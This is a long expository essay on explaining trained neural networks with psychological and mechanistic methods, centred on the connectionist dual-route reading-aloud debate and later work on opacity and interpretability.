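# Psychological and mechanistic explanations of trained neural networks

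## Trained networks and three ways of explaining them

An artificial neural network is a computer program in which many simple units pass numbers to one another along connections of different strengths. In a trained network, a learning procedure rather than a designer has set those strengths, using examples. Trained networks now translate, write software and hold conversations, but often nobody, including their builders, can say what procedure they follow. Psychologists face a similar difficulty with people, who read and remember without being able to report how. Some researchers therefore try to explain networks with the concepts and experiments of cognitive psychology, the study of how people perceive, remember and reason. Others doubt that those tools suit networks, or prefer to examine the network's internal parts directly.

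Explanations of a network come in three kinds. A behavioural explanation uses only the relation between inputs and outputs. A psychological model describes how a system does a task in terms of representations, processes and memory, without mentioning physical parts. A mechanistic explanation describes how the parts and their interactions produce the result. An old dispute about reading English words aloud is a good test case, because researchers tried all three on the same small networks.

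### Units, weights and hidden layers

Each unit holds a number, its activation, usually between 0 and 1. Each connection has a weight. Through a positive weight an active unit pushes another unit's activation up, and through a negative weight it pushes it down. Seidenberg and McClelland (1989), in *A Distributed, Developmental Model of Word Recognition and Naming*, whose network learned to read words aloud, computed the net input to unit $i$ as

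$$net_i = \sum_j w_{ij}a_j + bias_i$$

where $a_j$ is the activation of a sending unit, $w_{ij}$ is the weight on its connection to unit $i$, and the bias is a constant peculiar to unit $i$. A further formula squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

$$a_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-net_i}}$$

Suppose two units with activation 1 feed a third through weights of 3 and −1, and the third unit's bias is 0. Its net input is 2 and its activation is about 0.88. If the second weight were −3 instead, the activation would fall to 0.5. A network's processing consists of very many sums like this one, and what it has learned is stored in the weights and biases.

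A network with only an input layer and an output layer cannot learn certain simple tasks. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* gives the standard example, "exclusive or", in which the output should come on when exactly one of two inputs is on. Adding a layer of hidden units between input and output allows the network to learn such tasks. One hidden unit can respond when at least one input is on, another can respond when both are, and the output unit can subtract the second response from the first. A person can decide what each hidden unit responds to in a network this small, but training determines this in a network with hundreds of them.

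Training starts from random weights. The program presents an example, computes the output, and compares each output activation $a_i$ with its target $t_i$. The total error $E$ is the sum of the squared differences $(t_i-a_i)^2$. Each weight then changes by

$$\Delta w_{ij} = -\varepsilon\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial w_{ij}}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant, the learning rate. Weights that affect the error strongly change a lot, and the others hardly move. Hidden units pose a problem here, since they have no targets. Backpropagation, which Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published in 1986, gets round it by sending the error backwards through the weights, so that the program can work out how much each hidden unit contributed to the total. Nothing in this procedure refers to words, rules or meanings. It lowers a number.

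Training usually produces a distributed representation, in which each item is a pattern over many units and each unit helps code many items. Designers can also choose such a code for the input. Seidenberg and McClelland split a written word into triples of neighbouring letters, so that MAKE became _MA, MAK, AKE and KE_. Each triple switched on about 20 of 400 units, and each unit came on for any of 1,000 different triples. An observer can infer almost nothing about the word from one active unit and needs the whole pattern. The opposite is a local representation, in which a single unit might stand for "yacht".

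Large language models, the networks behind today's chat systems, keep the weights, the backpropagation and the distributed representations but arrange them differently. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes the usual design, the transformer. Text enters as tokens, which are words or fragments of words ("unhappiness" might split into "un", "h" and "appiness"), and each token becomes a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of blocks. In each block, components called attention heads move information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, so that the numbers for "bat" come to depend on whether "baseball" appeared before it. Layers much like the hidden layers of the 1980s then transform the result. After the last block, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. Engineers train the network to predict the next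 token in enormous quantities of text, and usually train it further to follow instructions. *Philosophy of Cognitive Science In the Age of Deep Learning* (Millière, 2024) attributes the gains over older networks to depth and to specialised components such as attention heads, along with more data and computing power. Large language models have billions of weights, whereas the reading network in *Generalization with Componential Attractors* (Plaut and McClelland, 1993) had 23,203 connections.

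### Reading aloud by one route or two

English spelling mostly follows rules but has many exceptions. For example, HAVE does not rhyme with GAVE, SAVE and CAVE. Skilled readers can pronounce exception words such as "yacht" and "colonel", as well as strings they have never seen, such as "slint" and "bleck". In *Connectionist Modelling and Cognitive Psychology*, the psychologist Coltheart explains these two abilities with the dual-route model. In this model, a reader has a store of known words, which supplies the pronunciation of "yacht", and a set of general spelling-to-sound rules, which supplies one for "slint". The reader needs both because the rules would make PINT rhyme with MINT, and the store has no entry for "slint". Coltheart had long argued that a single procedure could not, even in principle, handle both exception words and unfamiliar strings.

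Seidenberg and McClelland built what they took to be a counterexample. Their network had 400 units for spelling, 200 hidden units and 460 units for sound, and was trained on 2,897 one-syllable words. It contained no lexicon and no rules. After training, a wrong pronunciation fitted the output best for 77 of the words (2.7%), and 14 of those cases involved coding mistakes in the list of targets. The scoring was lenient, because they compared each output only with the listed pronunciation and with strings that differed from it by one phoneme (a single speech sound). Some errors looked human, such as pronouncing SPOOK with the vowel of BOOK. They claimed a single mechanism only for the direct step from spelling to sound. Their wider framework also included a pathway through meaning, but they did not build it.

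The network did badly on made-up words, and critics took this as support for two routes. Plaut, McClelland and Seidenberg (1995), in *Reading Exception Words and Pseudowords*, blamed the coding. The letter L has the same sound in LOG, GLAD and SPLIT, but the 1989 code put it in different triples in each word, so the network had to learn the correspondence separately for each triple. Their new code had one set of units for the opening consonants of a syllable, one for the vowel and one for the closing consonants, with separate units for groups such as TH. The 1993 network had 108 spelling units, 100 hidden units and 57 phoneme units, and it pronounced all but 10 of about 3,000 words correctly. Its hidden units also connected to one another, as did its phoneme units, so that activity settled gradually into a stable pattern. The 1995 network had three layers, and activity passed through them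 in one direction only. The table gives the percentage of made-up words that each reader pronounced according to the standard rules.

| Reader | Like HEAN (from the regular word DEAN) | Like HEAF (from the exception DEAF) | Control items like FRANE |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.8 | 78.3 | 88.6 |
| Seidenberg and McClelland, 1989 network | 60.5 | 53.5 | 51.0 |
| Plaut and McClelland, 1993 network | 97.7 | 69.8 | 88.8 |
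| Plaut and colleagues, 1995 networks | 94.2 | 69.8 | 88.8 |

The low scores in the middle column are partly due to strict scoring, so they are less damaging than they look. For example, a strict scorer expects GROOK to have the vowel of BOOT, the usual sound of OO, but 11 of the 12 words in the corpus that end in -OOK have the vowel of TOOK, and the networks used that vowel. If the scorer accepts any pronunciation that some real word with the same ending has, the error rate on these items drops to 4.1% for people and 2.3% for the 1995 networks.

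Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the code themselves, so a sceptic can still object that they built part of the solution into it. To address this objection, they trained another network that received plain letters by position and could shift the string along when it got stuck. It gave regular pronunciations to 88.8% of the control items and 95.3% of the HEAN type. So the hand-made code helped, but good scores on both kinds of item did not depend on it.

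### The same network, explained three ways

A behavioural explanation of the 1993 network needs only test items and a way to time the responses. Plaut and McClelland used the time the network took to settle as its response time. It settled faster on regular words than on exceptions (1.67 against 2.09 in the simulation's time units) and a little faster on common words than on rare ones (1.82 against 1.93). All ten words it got wrong were rare exceptions. They also reduced the activity of one part of the spelling at a time until the network mispronounced the word. In regular words the vowel sound depended on the vowel letters and hardly at all on the consonants around them, whereas in exception words it depended on the entire spelling. This partly explains why the network pronounces MAVE correctly although its training included GAVE but not MAVE, since a new first consonant doesn't disturb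 the rest of the pronunciation.

The psychological question is what procedure produces these regularities. It could be a store and a set of rules working side by side, or a single learned process that is sensitive to how consistently each bit of spelling goes with each sound. High scores on both words and made-up words don't show which is correct, because either procedure would produce them.

A mechanistic explanation must include what the units contribute. Here the hidden layer is the natural place to look, and the dispute was about what it contained.

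### Network architecture and functional architecture

Plaut and McClelland designed their network and knew its layout exactly, but they could not tell from the layout whether it used a single route. Training might have turned some hidden units into stand-ins for particular exception words and left the rest to handle the general correspondences. The network would then contain a dual-route system, although they had proposed it as an alternative to such systems. With different weights, the same connections could equally produce a process with no such division.

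Coltheart distinguishes network architecture from functional architecture. The network architecture is the arrangement of units, layers and connections, which the modeller chooses. The functional architecture is the set of processing steps and stores that the trained network uses, and it develops during training. Whether reading takes one route or two is a question about functional architecture. Coltheart thought this question was so hard to answer for large trained networks that he doubted their value to psychology.

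Plaut and McClelland did try to answer it. They removed each hidden unit in turn and recorded how much the error rose on exception words and on made-up words. If the network had split into one system for rules and another for exceptions, units that mattered for many exception words should have mattered for few made-up words, and the correlation across units would be negative. It was positive, at 0.43, so they concluded that the network had not split this way. Coltheart wrongly describes the 1993 network as a plain stack of layers, but this matters little, because the 1995 network was one and the same test there gave a correlation of 0.40.

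This is decent evidence against a clean split, though the test is crude. Some hidden units matter more than others for every kind of item, as Plaut and McClelland note, and this alone raises the correlation. The correlation could therefore hide a mild division of labour. The test would also miss two procedures that ran over the same units, because it only detects a split between units. Coltheart adds that the corpus held about 700 exception words and the network had only 100 hidden units, too few to give each exception its own unit.

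It is also unclear what should count as a route. At the output, the 1993 network treated regular words and exceptions quite differently, as the experiment with weakened spelling showed, but in the hidden layer the difference nearly vanished. Plaut and McClelland measured how closely an opening consonant's effect on the hidden pattern within a word resembled its effect when presented alone, and the average correlation was 0.776 for regular words and 0.731 for exceptions. One could therefore count two routes at the output but only one among the hidden units. The hidden units seem the better place to count, because the dual-route model posits independent mechanisms. The same question has come up for language models. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) report largely separate attention heads for copying text piece by piece and for copying it by meaning.

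### Marr's levels

The computational neuroscientist Marr (1982) proposed a scheme that helps sort these claims. He held that fully understanding an information-processing device requires understanding it at three levels, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register. The computational level covers what the device does and why. The register adds, and addition is the right operation because, for instance, the order of the goods should not change the bill. The algorithmic level covers how the device does this, which for the register means how it represents numbers and what procedure it follows, such as starting from the right and carrying. The implementation level covers the physical parts, which can differ even when the procedure is the same, as when a child adds with a pencil.

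In reading aloud, the computation is the mapping from English spelling to English sound. The mapping is irregular partly because spelling also preserves links between related words, as in SIGN and SIGNATURE. The procedure might be a store with rules or a single learned process. The parts that carry it out are units and weights. Functional architecture and psychological models therefore belong to the algorithmic level, while network architecture belongs to the implementation level.

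Mechanistic explanation starts at the implementation level, but it must go beyond that level to answer the question about routes. A reader couldn't tell from a complete and accurate list of the 23,203 connection strengths whether there are two routes. Plaut and McClelland's removal test was an attempt to work out the procedure from the parts. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies Marr's scheme to today's systems and places the study of circuits (groups of components that do a job together) under implementation. That classification fits the starting point of such work better than its goal.

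Behaviour is evidence that bears on more than one level, rather than a level of its own. Ku and colleagues use it at the computational level, where they compare a model's answers with what its training objective would favour, and at the algorithmic level, where they study its patterns of error. Marr trusted errors as evidence because different procedures fail in different ways when pushed to their limits. Perceptual experiments were the main reason he and Tomaso Poggio gave up their first account of how the brain matches the images from the two eyes. But Marr also stressed that the levels are only loosely coupled, so the same behaviour can come from more than one procedure.

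Language models fit this scheme oddly. Keller and Eisenmann point out that engineers understand the hardware, can write down the program as a series of matrix multiplications, and chose the training objective themselves. But they don't know the learned procedure, which is the middle of the scheme. The top is also less secure than it seems, because a training objective sets targets for the examples in the training data and leaves open what the network should do elsewhere. The reading corpus had no target for GROOK, so the answer came from whatever procedure the network had learned.

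### Explaining networks and explaining minds

Millière asks what deep learning can do for cognitive science and what cognitive science can do for deep learning. Writers often conflate the two questions, but whether psychological models explain networks is separate from whether networks explain human minds. The dual-route model, for example, might be right about people and wrong about every trained network, or the reverse. This report is about explaining the networks.

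The question about humans still recurs, and the reading dispute shows why. Coltheart, Seidenberg and McClelland were arguing about how people read, and they treated the network as fairly limited evidence. If a single process can pronounce both "yacht" and "slint", then Coltheart's claim that this is impossible is false, and he accepted that the dispute would then depend on experiments with human readers. Plaut and colleagues likewise said that they had answered only one of the arguments for two routes. The correlation of 0.43 describes a network, and drawing a conclusion about readers from it requires the extra premise that they use the same procedure.

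Most psychological models that researchers test on networks were built to explain people and come with human data. When Feucht and colleagues disabled the attention heads that copy text piece by piece, the models began to paraphrase, which they compared to a brain-injured patient reading CANARY as "parrot". This comparison suggests where to look inside the model, but it doesn't establish that the model and the patient use the same procedure. If a modeller offers a trained network as a theory of the mind, the network's own workings have to be explained first, or psychologists will have another system they don't understand.

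## The argument that trained networks are opaque to psychology

Many writers call trained networks opaque, or black boxes, and some conclude that psychology can neither explain them nor learn from them. The claim of opacity is puzzling at first, because a network's builders can print every weight. AI3SD's talk *Interpreting opacity* starts from the observation that designers know everything that happens inside these systems, and usually all the data that went into them, yet still describe them as uninterpretable. So the designers must lack something other than access to the network's parts.

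### What it means for a network to be opaque

The philosopher Paul Humphreys offered an influential definition in 2009, when he was writing about computer simulations in science. A process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if X does not know, at t, all the elements of the process that matter for knowledge of it. If $R$ is the set of relevant elements and $K_{X,t}$ is the set that X knows at that time, the process is opaque to X when

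$$R \not\subseteq K_{X,t}$$

Humphreys calls a process essentially opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X ever to know all of $R$.

On this definition, a process is opaque to a particular person, and it can stop being opaque to them. Opacity also depends on the question being asked, because the question determines which elements of the process are relevant. Plaut and McClelland knew every connection strength in their reading network. This was enough to calculate its output for MAVE, but not to tell whether it used one route or two to read.

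Later writers classify opacity differently. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) treats opacity as a matter of degree. It distinguishes systems that are opaque in practice, to users without the right skills, from those that are opaque in principle, to every human being, and it puts virtually all systems trained on large datasets in both groups. Burrell (2016), whose list appears in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), traces opacity to scale and complexity, to technical illiteracy, and to corporate or state secrecy. Secrecy is an obstacle for a psychologist who wants to study a commercial language model, unless the company publishes the weights.

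Researchers also disagree about whether opacity comes from the network or from the people studying it. Facchini and Termine describe a "received view" that opacity is an intrinsic property of these systems, a by-product of their complexity and of parts that don't work as symbols. Søgaard's *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* considers five common properties of deep networks and two kinds of opacity, and argues that each kind stems from only one of the five properties. Beisbart (2026) attributes opacity partly to researchers' current lack of informative higher-level descriptions of the models. He thinks the word could be clarified either as an umbrella term for many difficulties or as the name of one specific problem. Raleigh and Knoks (2025) also discuss the concept in *Clarifying the Opacity of Neural Networks*.

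For psychology, it matters most which of three situations an opaque network is in:

- Its functional architecture is not yet known. More research could fix this.
- Its functional architecture is too complex to grasp. Too many elements matter for a person to follow the computation in a reasonable time, as *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) puts it. Researchers would then need a simpler description that leaves things out.
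- No psychological description is true of it. No amount of research would turn one up, although a mechanistic explanation might still succeed.

Either of these situations can occur without the other. Green (2001), in *Scientific Models, Connectionist Networks, and Cognitive Science*, works out by hand the output of a network with five units. Given inputs of 1 and 0, its hidden units reach 0.5 and 0.4, and its output unit receives 1.07, just enough to pass its threshold of 1 and switch on. He remarks that the network calculates nothing of importance. Everything about it is easy to understand, yet it has no memory or inference to describe. Conversely, a network with billions of weights might have a simple psychological description that nobody has found. The physics review warns against inferring obscurity from size, because training often leads large networks to simple representations, and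 it reports many cases of this.

### Networks without a theory

Psychologists wrote simulations long before they trained networks, and Coltheart describes two benefits of doing so. If a program based on a theory of reading can read, the theory describes a procedure that works, so it remains a possible account of how people read. Writing the program also exposes gaps in the theory, because the programmer must decide many details that the theorist never thought about. But in both cases someone had a theory before writing the program. When backpropagation sets the weights, the network's success shows only that some procedure works, and nobody has stated what that procedure is.

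In *Networks and Theories*, McCloskey (1991) argued that connectionist networks are neither theories nor simulations of theories, though they may help researchers develop theories. Green illustrates the gap between a network and a theory with an imaginary historian, who codes the political and economic conditions before many past uprisings and trains a network to output what happened next. The network is right about most of them, including the French Revolution. But its hidden units correspond to nothing in history or political science, so the historian still has no theory of revolutions.

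In Green's account, McCloskey thought such a network could help to develop a theory if researchers treated it like a laboratory animal. They can do things to a network that they could never do to a person, and they know its structure exactly. Green objects that experiments on rats inform us about people because the two species share much of their physiology and evolutionary history, whereas nobody has shown that people and networks are similarly related. This is a good objection to generalising from networks to people, but it does not apply when researchers want to explain the network itself, just as a zoologist who studies rats for their own sake does not have to show that they resemble us.

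Green also denies that work on networks is empirical. He argues that a network is a formal system, so running it is like carrying out a mathematical derivation, and the result could not have been different. He is right that the result is fixed, but investigators still have to find out what it is. Plaut and McClelland had to run their removal test to learn whether the network had split into two systems, even though the weights had already determined the outcome.

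McCloskey's conclusion is hard to reject if it concerns only the finished network. A table of weights explains nothing by itself, as we saw with the question of the two routes. Seidenberg replied that the theory lies in general connectionist principles, and Goldsmith replied that models do different jobs in building a theory. McCloskey's point is also no objection to studying the network itself, since an object of study, such as a rat, doesn't have to be a theory of itself.

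### What the units and connections stand for

Scientific theories often postulate things that nobody can observe directly. Green (1998), in *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?*, holds that in traditional theories these things are fairly close to the observations the theories explain. A connectionist model instead postulates hundreds of units and connections that are far removed from anything observable in cognition. Many of the model's features are therefore relatively optional, and it is unclear what a psychologist learns from its success.

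In his 2001 paper, Green develops this into a dilemma. He distinguishes what an element of a theory stands for in the world from what a belief or thought is about. In a diagram of an atom, a circle stands for an electron, and the electron isn't about anything. In a psychological theory, a symbol might stand for somebody's belief, and the belief is about, say, dogs. Connectionists discuss at length what their units are about, but Green first asks what the units stand for. They might be neurons. Connectionists hesitate to say so, partly because the connections leaving a real neuron either all excite or all inhibit, whereas trained networks need a mixture. The units might instead be concepts or beliefs, but connectionists deny this too. If a unit stands for a whole group of neurons, symbolic theories can be defended in the same way, since groups of neurons can also carry out symbolic operations.

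Green discusses Opie's defence that all scientific models idealise. Physicists use frictionless surfaces, for example, and some elements of a good model may even be pure fictions. Green accepts this but insists that at least some elements must correspond to something real, and he wants connectionists to say which ones do.

This argument is only partly right as a criticism of networks offered as theories of the human mind. Its weakness is in the phrase "relatively optional". If a result stays the same when the optional features change, it does not depend on them. For example, the 1993 and 1995 reading networks gave the same result about the two routes despite differing in such features.

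When the network itself is being explained, Green's question applies to the psychological terms instead of the units and connections. Nobody has to postulate units and connections, since anyone with the file can read them. But if somebody describes a network as having a lexicon and a set of rules, what in the network do "lexicon" and "rule" stand for? Green thinks that for some networks the answer is nothing. He trained a network on 80% of the standard transformations of propositional logic, and it performed the remaining 20% correctly. He holds that nobody can describe its hidden layer in logical terms, because the process that turns conditionals into disjunctions also performs every other transformation. His claim that no psychological description is true of the hidden layer needs more support than a failure to see one. Dawson's analyses of other small networks, for example, did find interpretable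 structure among hidden units.

### Finding the functional architecture

Coltheart lists six problems with using backpropagation to study people. Only one, that a large network's functional architecture is hard to discover, bears directly on explaining networks. The other five concern how well networks match people. The strongest of these are his points about random starting weights and the number of hidden units.

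A network's weights fix a point in a space with one dimension per weight, which for the 1993 reading network meant more than 23,000 dimensions. The network would pronounce the words correctly at many points in that space. Backpropagation can't train a network whose weights all start equal, so modellers start from random values, usually small ones. The solution that training reaches may depend on this arbitrary start, and Coltheart sees no reason why it should be the one people use. Small starting weights might even prevent training from reaching the human solution.

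However, counting points in weight space exaggerates the difficulty. Swapping two hidden units along with all their connections moves the network to a different point without changing what it computes. A hundred hidden units allow about 10¹⁵⁸ such rearrangements, all with the same functional architecture. The difficulty depends on how many different functional architectures training produces, which researchers can investigate by training the same design many times from different starting weights.

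*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes prediction opacity, which concerns how a finished network gets from input to output, from learning opacity, which concerns how training produced that network. It attributes learning opacity to feedback, context sensitivity and sensitive dependence on initial conditions. Random starting weights are a clear example of such dependence. They may prevent an investigator from explaining why training produced a particular network, but the investigator can still examine that network.

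The number of hidden units is also arbitrary, so Coltheart proposes an experiment with enough of them for a local solution. The experimenter uses 100 exception words, some regular words, and a network with more than 100 hidden units. The experimenter first sets the weights by hand so that each exception word has its own unit and the remaining units handle the general correspondences, then checks that the network reads both the exceptions and made-up words. Next, the experimenter repeatedly randomises the weights and trains the network by backpropagation, to see whether training ever finds the local solution already shown to work. In what Coltheart calls his extremely limited experience, networks end up with distributed solutions even when local ones are available. If people use a local solution, trained networks will mislead psychologists. He therefore favours models that the psychologist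 wires by hand, after working out the functional architecture from human data.

The advice to hand-wire networks makes sense for someone who studies people, but it would remove what someone who studies networks wants to explain. If trained networks consistently learn distributed solutions, that would be a discovery about how they learn. Their functional architecture is still hard to find, but this difficulty concerns what investigators don't yet know. Feucht and colleagues partly addressed it by reporting separate copying heads in models far larger than any Coltheart discussed.

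### Rakover's explanatory-limit argument

Rakover (2022), in *How Can Behavior Be Understood if Its Explanation is Not Comprehended?*, turns opacity into an argument about cognitive psychology as a whole. He is concerned with "progressive AI models", by which he means deep networks and similar systems that predict human behaviour in areas such as memory, face recognition and language. His premises are:

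1. Cognitive psychology aims to explain and understand human behaviour.
2. It rests on an analogy between the mind and a computer.
3. Progressive AI models, developed within its framework, are currently the most successful at predicting behaviour, but nobody understands them, including their creators.
4. The programs that researchers have written to explain these models have had little success.
5. A good scientific theory must both explain and predict.

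Rakover concludes that these models give at best a partial understanding of human behaviour, and that cognitive psychology is perhaps approaching the limits of what it can explain. He restricts the argument to the present and allows that better models may come.

Rakover explains how programmers can fail to understand a program they wrote by comparing them to people who set the rules of chess. The rules distinguish chess from checkers, but they can't explain why Mikhail Botvinnik was one of the greatest players. The equations behind a network are likewise a framework within which something very complex develops. The analogy illustrates the difference between network architecture and functional architecture well, but it helps psychology more than Rakover allows. He attributes Botvinnik's dominance to strategy, an instant grasp of positions, thinking ahead, nerves and an understanding of opponents.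 These are mostly psychological notions, and they explain what the rules cannot. The analogy is therefore a reason to look for a similar description of a trained network, though it doesn't prove that one exists.

Premises 1 and 2 describe the field fairly, but the computer analogy does not depend on trained networks. The dual-route model also treats reading as information processing, and it is easy to follow. Premise 3 has weaker support, because Rakover chooses not to discuss particular models in detail and so gives no case where a network predicts some behaviour better than a psychological theory does. Engineers also built many systems of the kinds he lists, such as image classifiers, to perform tasks, not to explain behaviour.

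Premise 5 weakens the conclusion about limits. If a theory has to explain, then a network that only predicts isn't psychology's best theory, however accurate it is. Psychologists can keep theories that explain more, even if they predict less well. The warning about limits therefore applies mainly to psychologists who put prediction first, as Yarkoni and Westfall (2017) recommend, and Rakover himself rejects that recommendation.

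Interpretability research since 2022 has made part of premise 4 out of date. Rakover relied largely on reviews from 2019 and 2021, and the methods he describes mostly identify which input features or groups of nodes contributed to an output. The studies Raleigh and Knoks cite include later work on circuits in language models for identifying the indirect object of a sentence, comparing numbers and adding. Rakover's example of a high level of explanation is a detailed mechanism that leads from specific inputs to a specific output. Circuit studies aim to find such mechanisms for narrow tasks, but nobody has explained a whole large language model this way. *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* recommends using the coordinated discovery strategies of the life sciences to uncover how such systems are organised as a whole, and in 2026 Beisbart still considered higher-level descriptions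 to be missing. The claim that "nobody understands them" is therefore too strong for some of the things these models do, but still about right for the models as wholes.

#### The regress of explanations

Rakover adds that an explanation nobody understands needs its own explanation, and if that one is also obscure, it needs another, and so on without end. He raises this worry about explanatory programs, and it is fair when the program is itself a large network. But the regress stops at the first explanation somebody understands, such as Plaut and McClelland's removal test, where a reader can follow what they did and why it bears on the two routes. Understanding an explanation also doesn't require a further explanation of why it is true. A person who knows no physics can understand that a kettle boiled because someone switched it on.

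Sullivan (2022) disputes the inference that a phenomenon must be obscure because the model of it is. She argues that the main limit on understanding is a lack of evidence connecting the model to its target, not the model's complexity or black-box nature. In the case of Green's historian, even a transparent network would teach little about revolutions without evidence that revolutions work the same way. Her argument is a serious reply to Rakover when the target is people. It doesn't help someone who wants to explain the network itself, because the model is then also the target, so no evidence is needed to connect them and the only obstacle is the network's opacity.

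#### Psychology's methods and the needless network

Taylor and Taylor (2021) proposed using the experimental methods of cognitive psychology to explain networks. Rakover objects that psychology shares its methodology with the rest of science, and that this methodology produced the incomprehensible models. He therefore finds it unclear why it should necessarily produce successful explanations of them. But building something and testing hypotheses about it are different activities. A chemist can use scientific methods to make a drug without knowing how it works, and later use them to find out. The word "necessarily" also makes the standard too strict, since no method guarantees success, and Rakover grants that such attempts need not fail completely.

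Rakover's last argument is a dilemma. Let T* be an incomprehensible model that serves as a theory of some behaviour, and let T be an understandable theory of how T* works. Investigators can test T by checking whether it predicts what T* will predict under given conditions. If it fails, T is inadequate. If it succeeds, T can predict the behaviour as well as T* does and is also understandable, so T* is unnecessary. Either way, he concludes, psychologists must develop a theory that both predicts and can be understood.

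The argument depends on treating T* as a theory of B. If T* is instead the thing to be explained, a successful T can't make it unnecessary, just as a correct theory of the liver doesn't make livers unnecessary. Rakover comes close to seeing this when he says that the models have become new phenomena that need explaining, but he then goes back to treating them as theories of human behaviour.

Even on his terms, the dilemma overlooks the difference between a theory of the network and a theory of people. A theory of the network has to match the network even where it differs from people. The 1989 reading network pronounced SPOOK with the vowel of BOOK, so a correct theory of that network must predict this pronunciation, whereas a correct theory of skilled readers must not. T therefore replaces T* as an account of people only to the extent that T* was right about people. If researchers did find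 a clear theory of human behaviour by studying a network, they could then discard the network and still count the project a success.

Rakover's separate reason for doubting that these models can fully explain people is that the models lack consciousness. This objection concerns human behaviour and does not affect the explanation of networks.

### Whether there are discrete beliefs to find

Even if Coltheart's and Rakover's arguments are right, a trained network may have a psychological organisation that investigators have failed to find. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, give a reason to think that some networks have no organisation of the expected kind. They argue that if networks of a certain sort are the right account of human memory, then beliefs, as common sense conceives them, do not exist. They don't argue that these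 networks are the right account, but their claims about what such networks contain matter for explaining any trained network.

Ramsey, Stich and Garon hold that common sense is committed to propositional modularity, the view that beliefs are functionally discrete, have a meaning that someone can state, and cause other beliefs and actions. For example, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Inspector Clouseau may believe that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train no longer runs. Either belief would expose the butler's alibi as a lie, and common sense assumes that there is a fact about which one Clouseau used.

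Ramsey and colleagues then trained a network, Network A, to judge sixteen propositions true or false. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They stopped training when its output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The table shows the training set, with a dash for each proposition that was not in the set.

| | Fur | Paws | Fleas | Legs | Scales | Fins | Gills |
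|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have | true | true | true | true | false | false | – |
| Cats have | true | true | true | – | – | false | false |
| Fish have | – | – | false | false | true | true | true |

In Ramsey, Stich and Garon's Network A, every answer draws on many weights and hidden units, and every weight helps to encode many propositions. They conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of one proposition played a causal role in an answer. They also trained Network B on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, and no identifiable part of B held the extra fact. Both networks encode that dogs have fur, but they share no feature describable in terms of units and weights that would explain this. Stich had made a similar point about retraining two years earlier in *From connectionism to eliminativism*.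 When a network learns to answer no where it used to answer yes, weights change throughout the network, whereas a symbolic model would add a negation to one stored sentence.

These small networks are a weak test because one regularity in the table covers all sixteen answers. Dogs and cats have the first four features, and fish have the last three. The regularity also covers two propositions outside the training set, since Network A correctly accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales". A network that learned it could answer correctly without storing sixteen separate facts, so the failure to find them is unsurprising. The comparison with Network B also lacks a control. Two networks trained on the same sixteen propositions from different random weights could differ just as widely, so the differences between A and B may not be due to the proposition about eggs.

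Ramsey and colleagues consider the reply that a belief is a pattern of activation across the hidden units, such as Network A's pattern for "Dogs have fur", (21, 75, 73, 12). They answer that people believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it, whereas a network has a given pattern only while it processes the relevant input. They also consider whether a belief could be a lasting disposition to produce the pattern. They answer that such dispositions are inseparable in a distributed network, so nobody can say that one was active and another idle, as common sense says of Clouseau's beliefs.

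The philosopher Andy Clark denied that common sense makes any such demands. Following Daniel Dennett, he held that a system has beliefs if an observer can reliably predict its behaviour by crediting it with beliefs and desires, largely regardless of what is inside it. Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, replied that what ordinary people presuppose about beliefs is an empirical question, which philosophers can't settle by reflection alone. This dispute matters less for cognitive psychology than for common sense. The dual-route model is explicitly about internal stores and processes, so it could predict a network's behaviour without being true of the network.

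Ramsey and colleagues concede that a network might have a hidden encoding in which sentences are discrete, and that discovering one would seriously undermine their argument. A word processor, for example, may scatter a sentence across a computer's memory so that nobody could spot it by looking, but the sentence is still discrete if someone who knew enough could erase it and leave the others untouched. They leave it to critics to show that a network is likely to have such an encoding.

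Large language models allow a fairer test, because they store many facts that no regularity predicts, such as the capitals of countries. Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, altered the weights of a single layer so that a model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The change largely held when the prompt was reworded, and it largely left other facts intact. This looks like the test that Ramsey and colleagues described, but successful editing is only modest evidence that the model stored the fact separately. Hase and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that where a fact seemed to be stored was a poor guide to where an edit would work best. An edit may therefore add a new answer without removing the old fact.

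Clouseau's case calls for a different experiment, one that tests whether a particular state contributed to a particular inference. Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When they replaced internal activity representing Texas with activity representing California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. The activity was a pattern over many units, yet they could say what it meant and change it by itself. This is strong evidence against the idea that distributed coding rules out discrete, meaningful causes. However, the activity was a passing state, and Ramsey and colleagues had already refused to count such states as beliefs. Whether the model's lasting knowledge also divides into separate items is a question about its weights, and on that question the editing experiments weaken Ramsey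 and colleagues' argument without refuting it.

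## The argument that connectionist principles explain trained networks

McCloskey and Green looked for a theory among a network's units and weights and didn't find one. Connectionists reply that the theory consists instead of connectionist principles, which are general claims about how networks of simple units learn and process information, and that a trained network is one case these principles cover. Similarly, physicists explain why water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain by citing the lower air pressure, without following any single molecule.

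Several writers contributed to this argument. Put together, it has three premises:

1. To explain what a system does, it is enough to derive it from general principles and the system's particular circumstances.
2. Networks that learn through small, error-reducing changes to their weights obey such principles.
3. The principles concern properties that survive changes to individual units and weights.

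If all three premises are true, a psychologist can explain a trained network of any size without describing it unit by unit. Experiments and mathematics give premises 2 and 3 some support. Premise 1 is weaker because it depends on what someone wants to know about the network.

### Descriptive and explanatory theories

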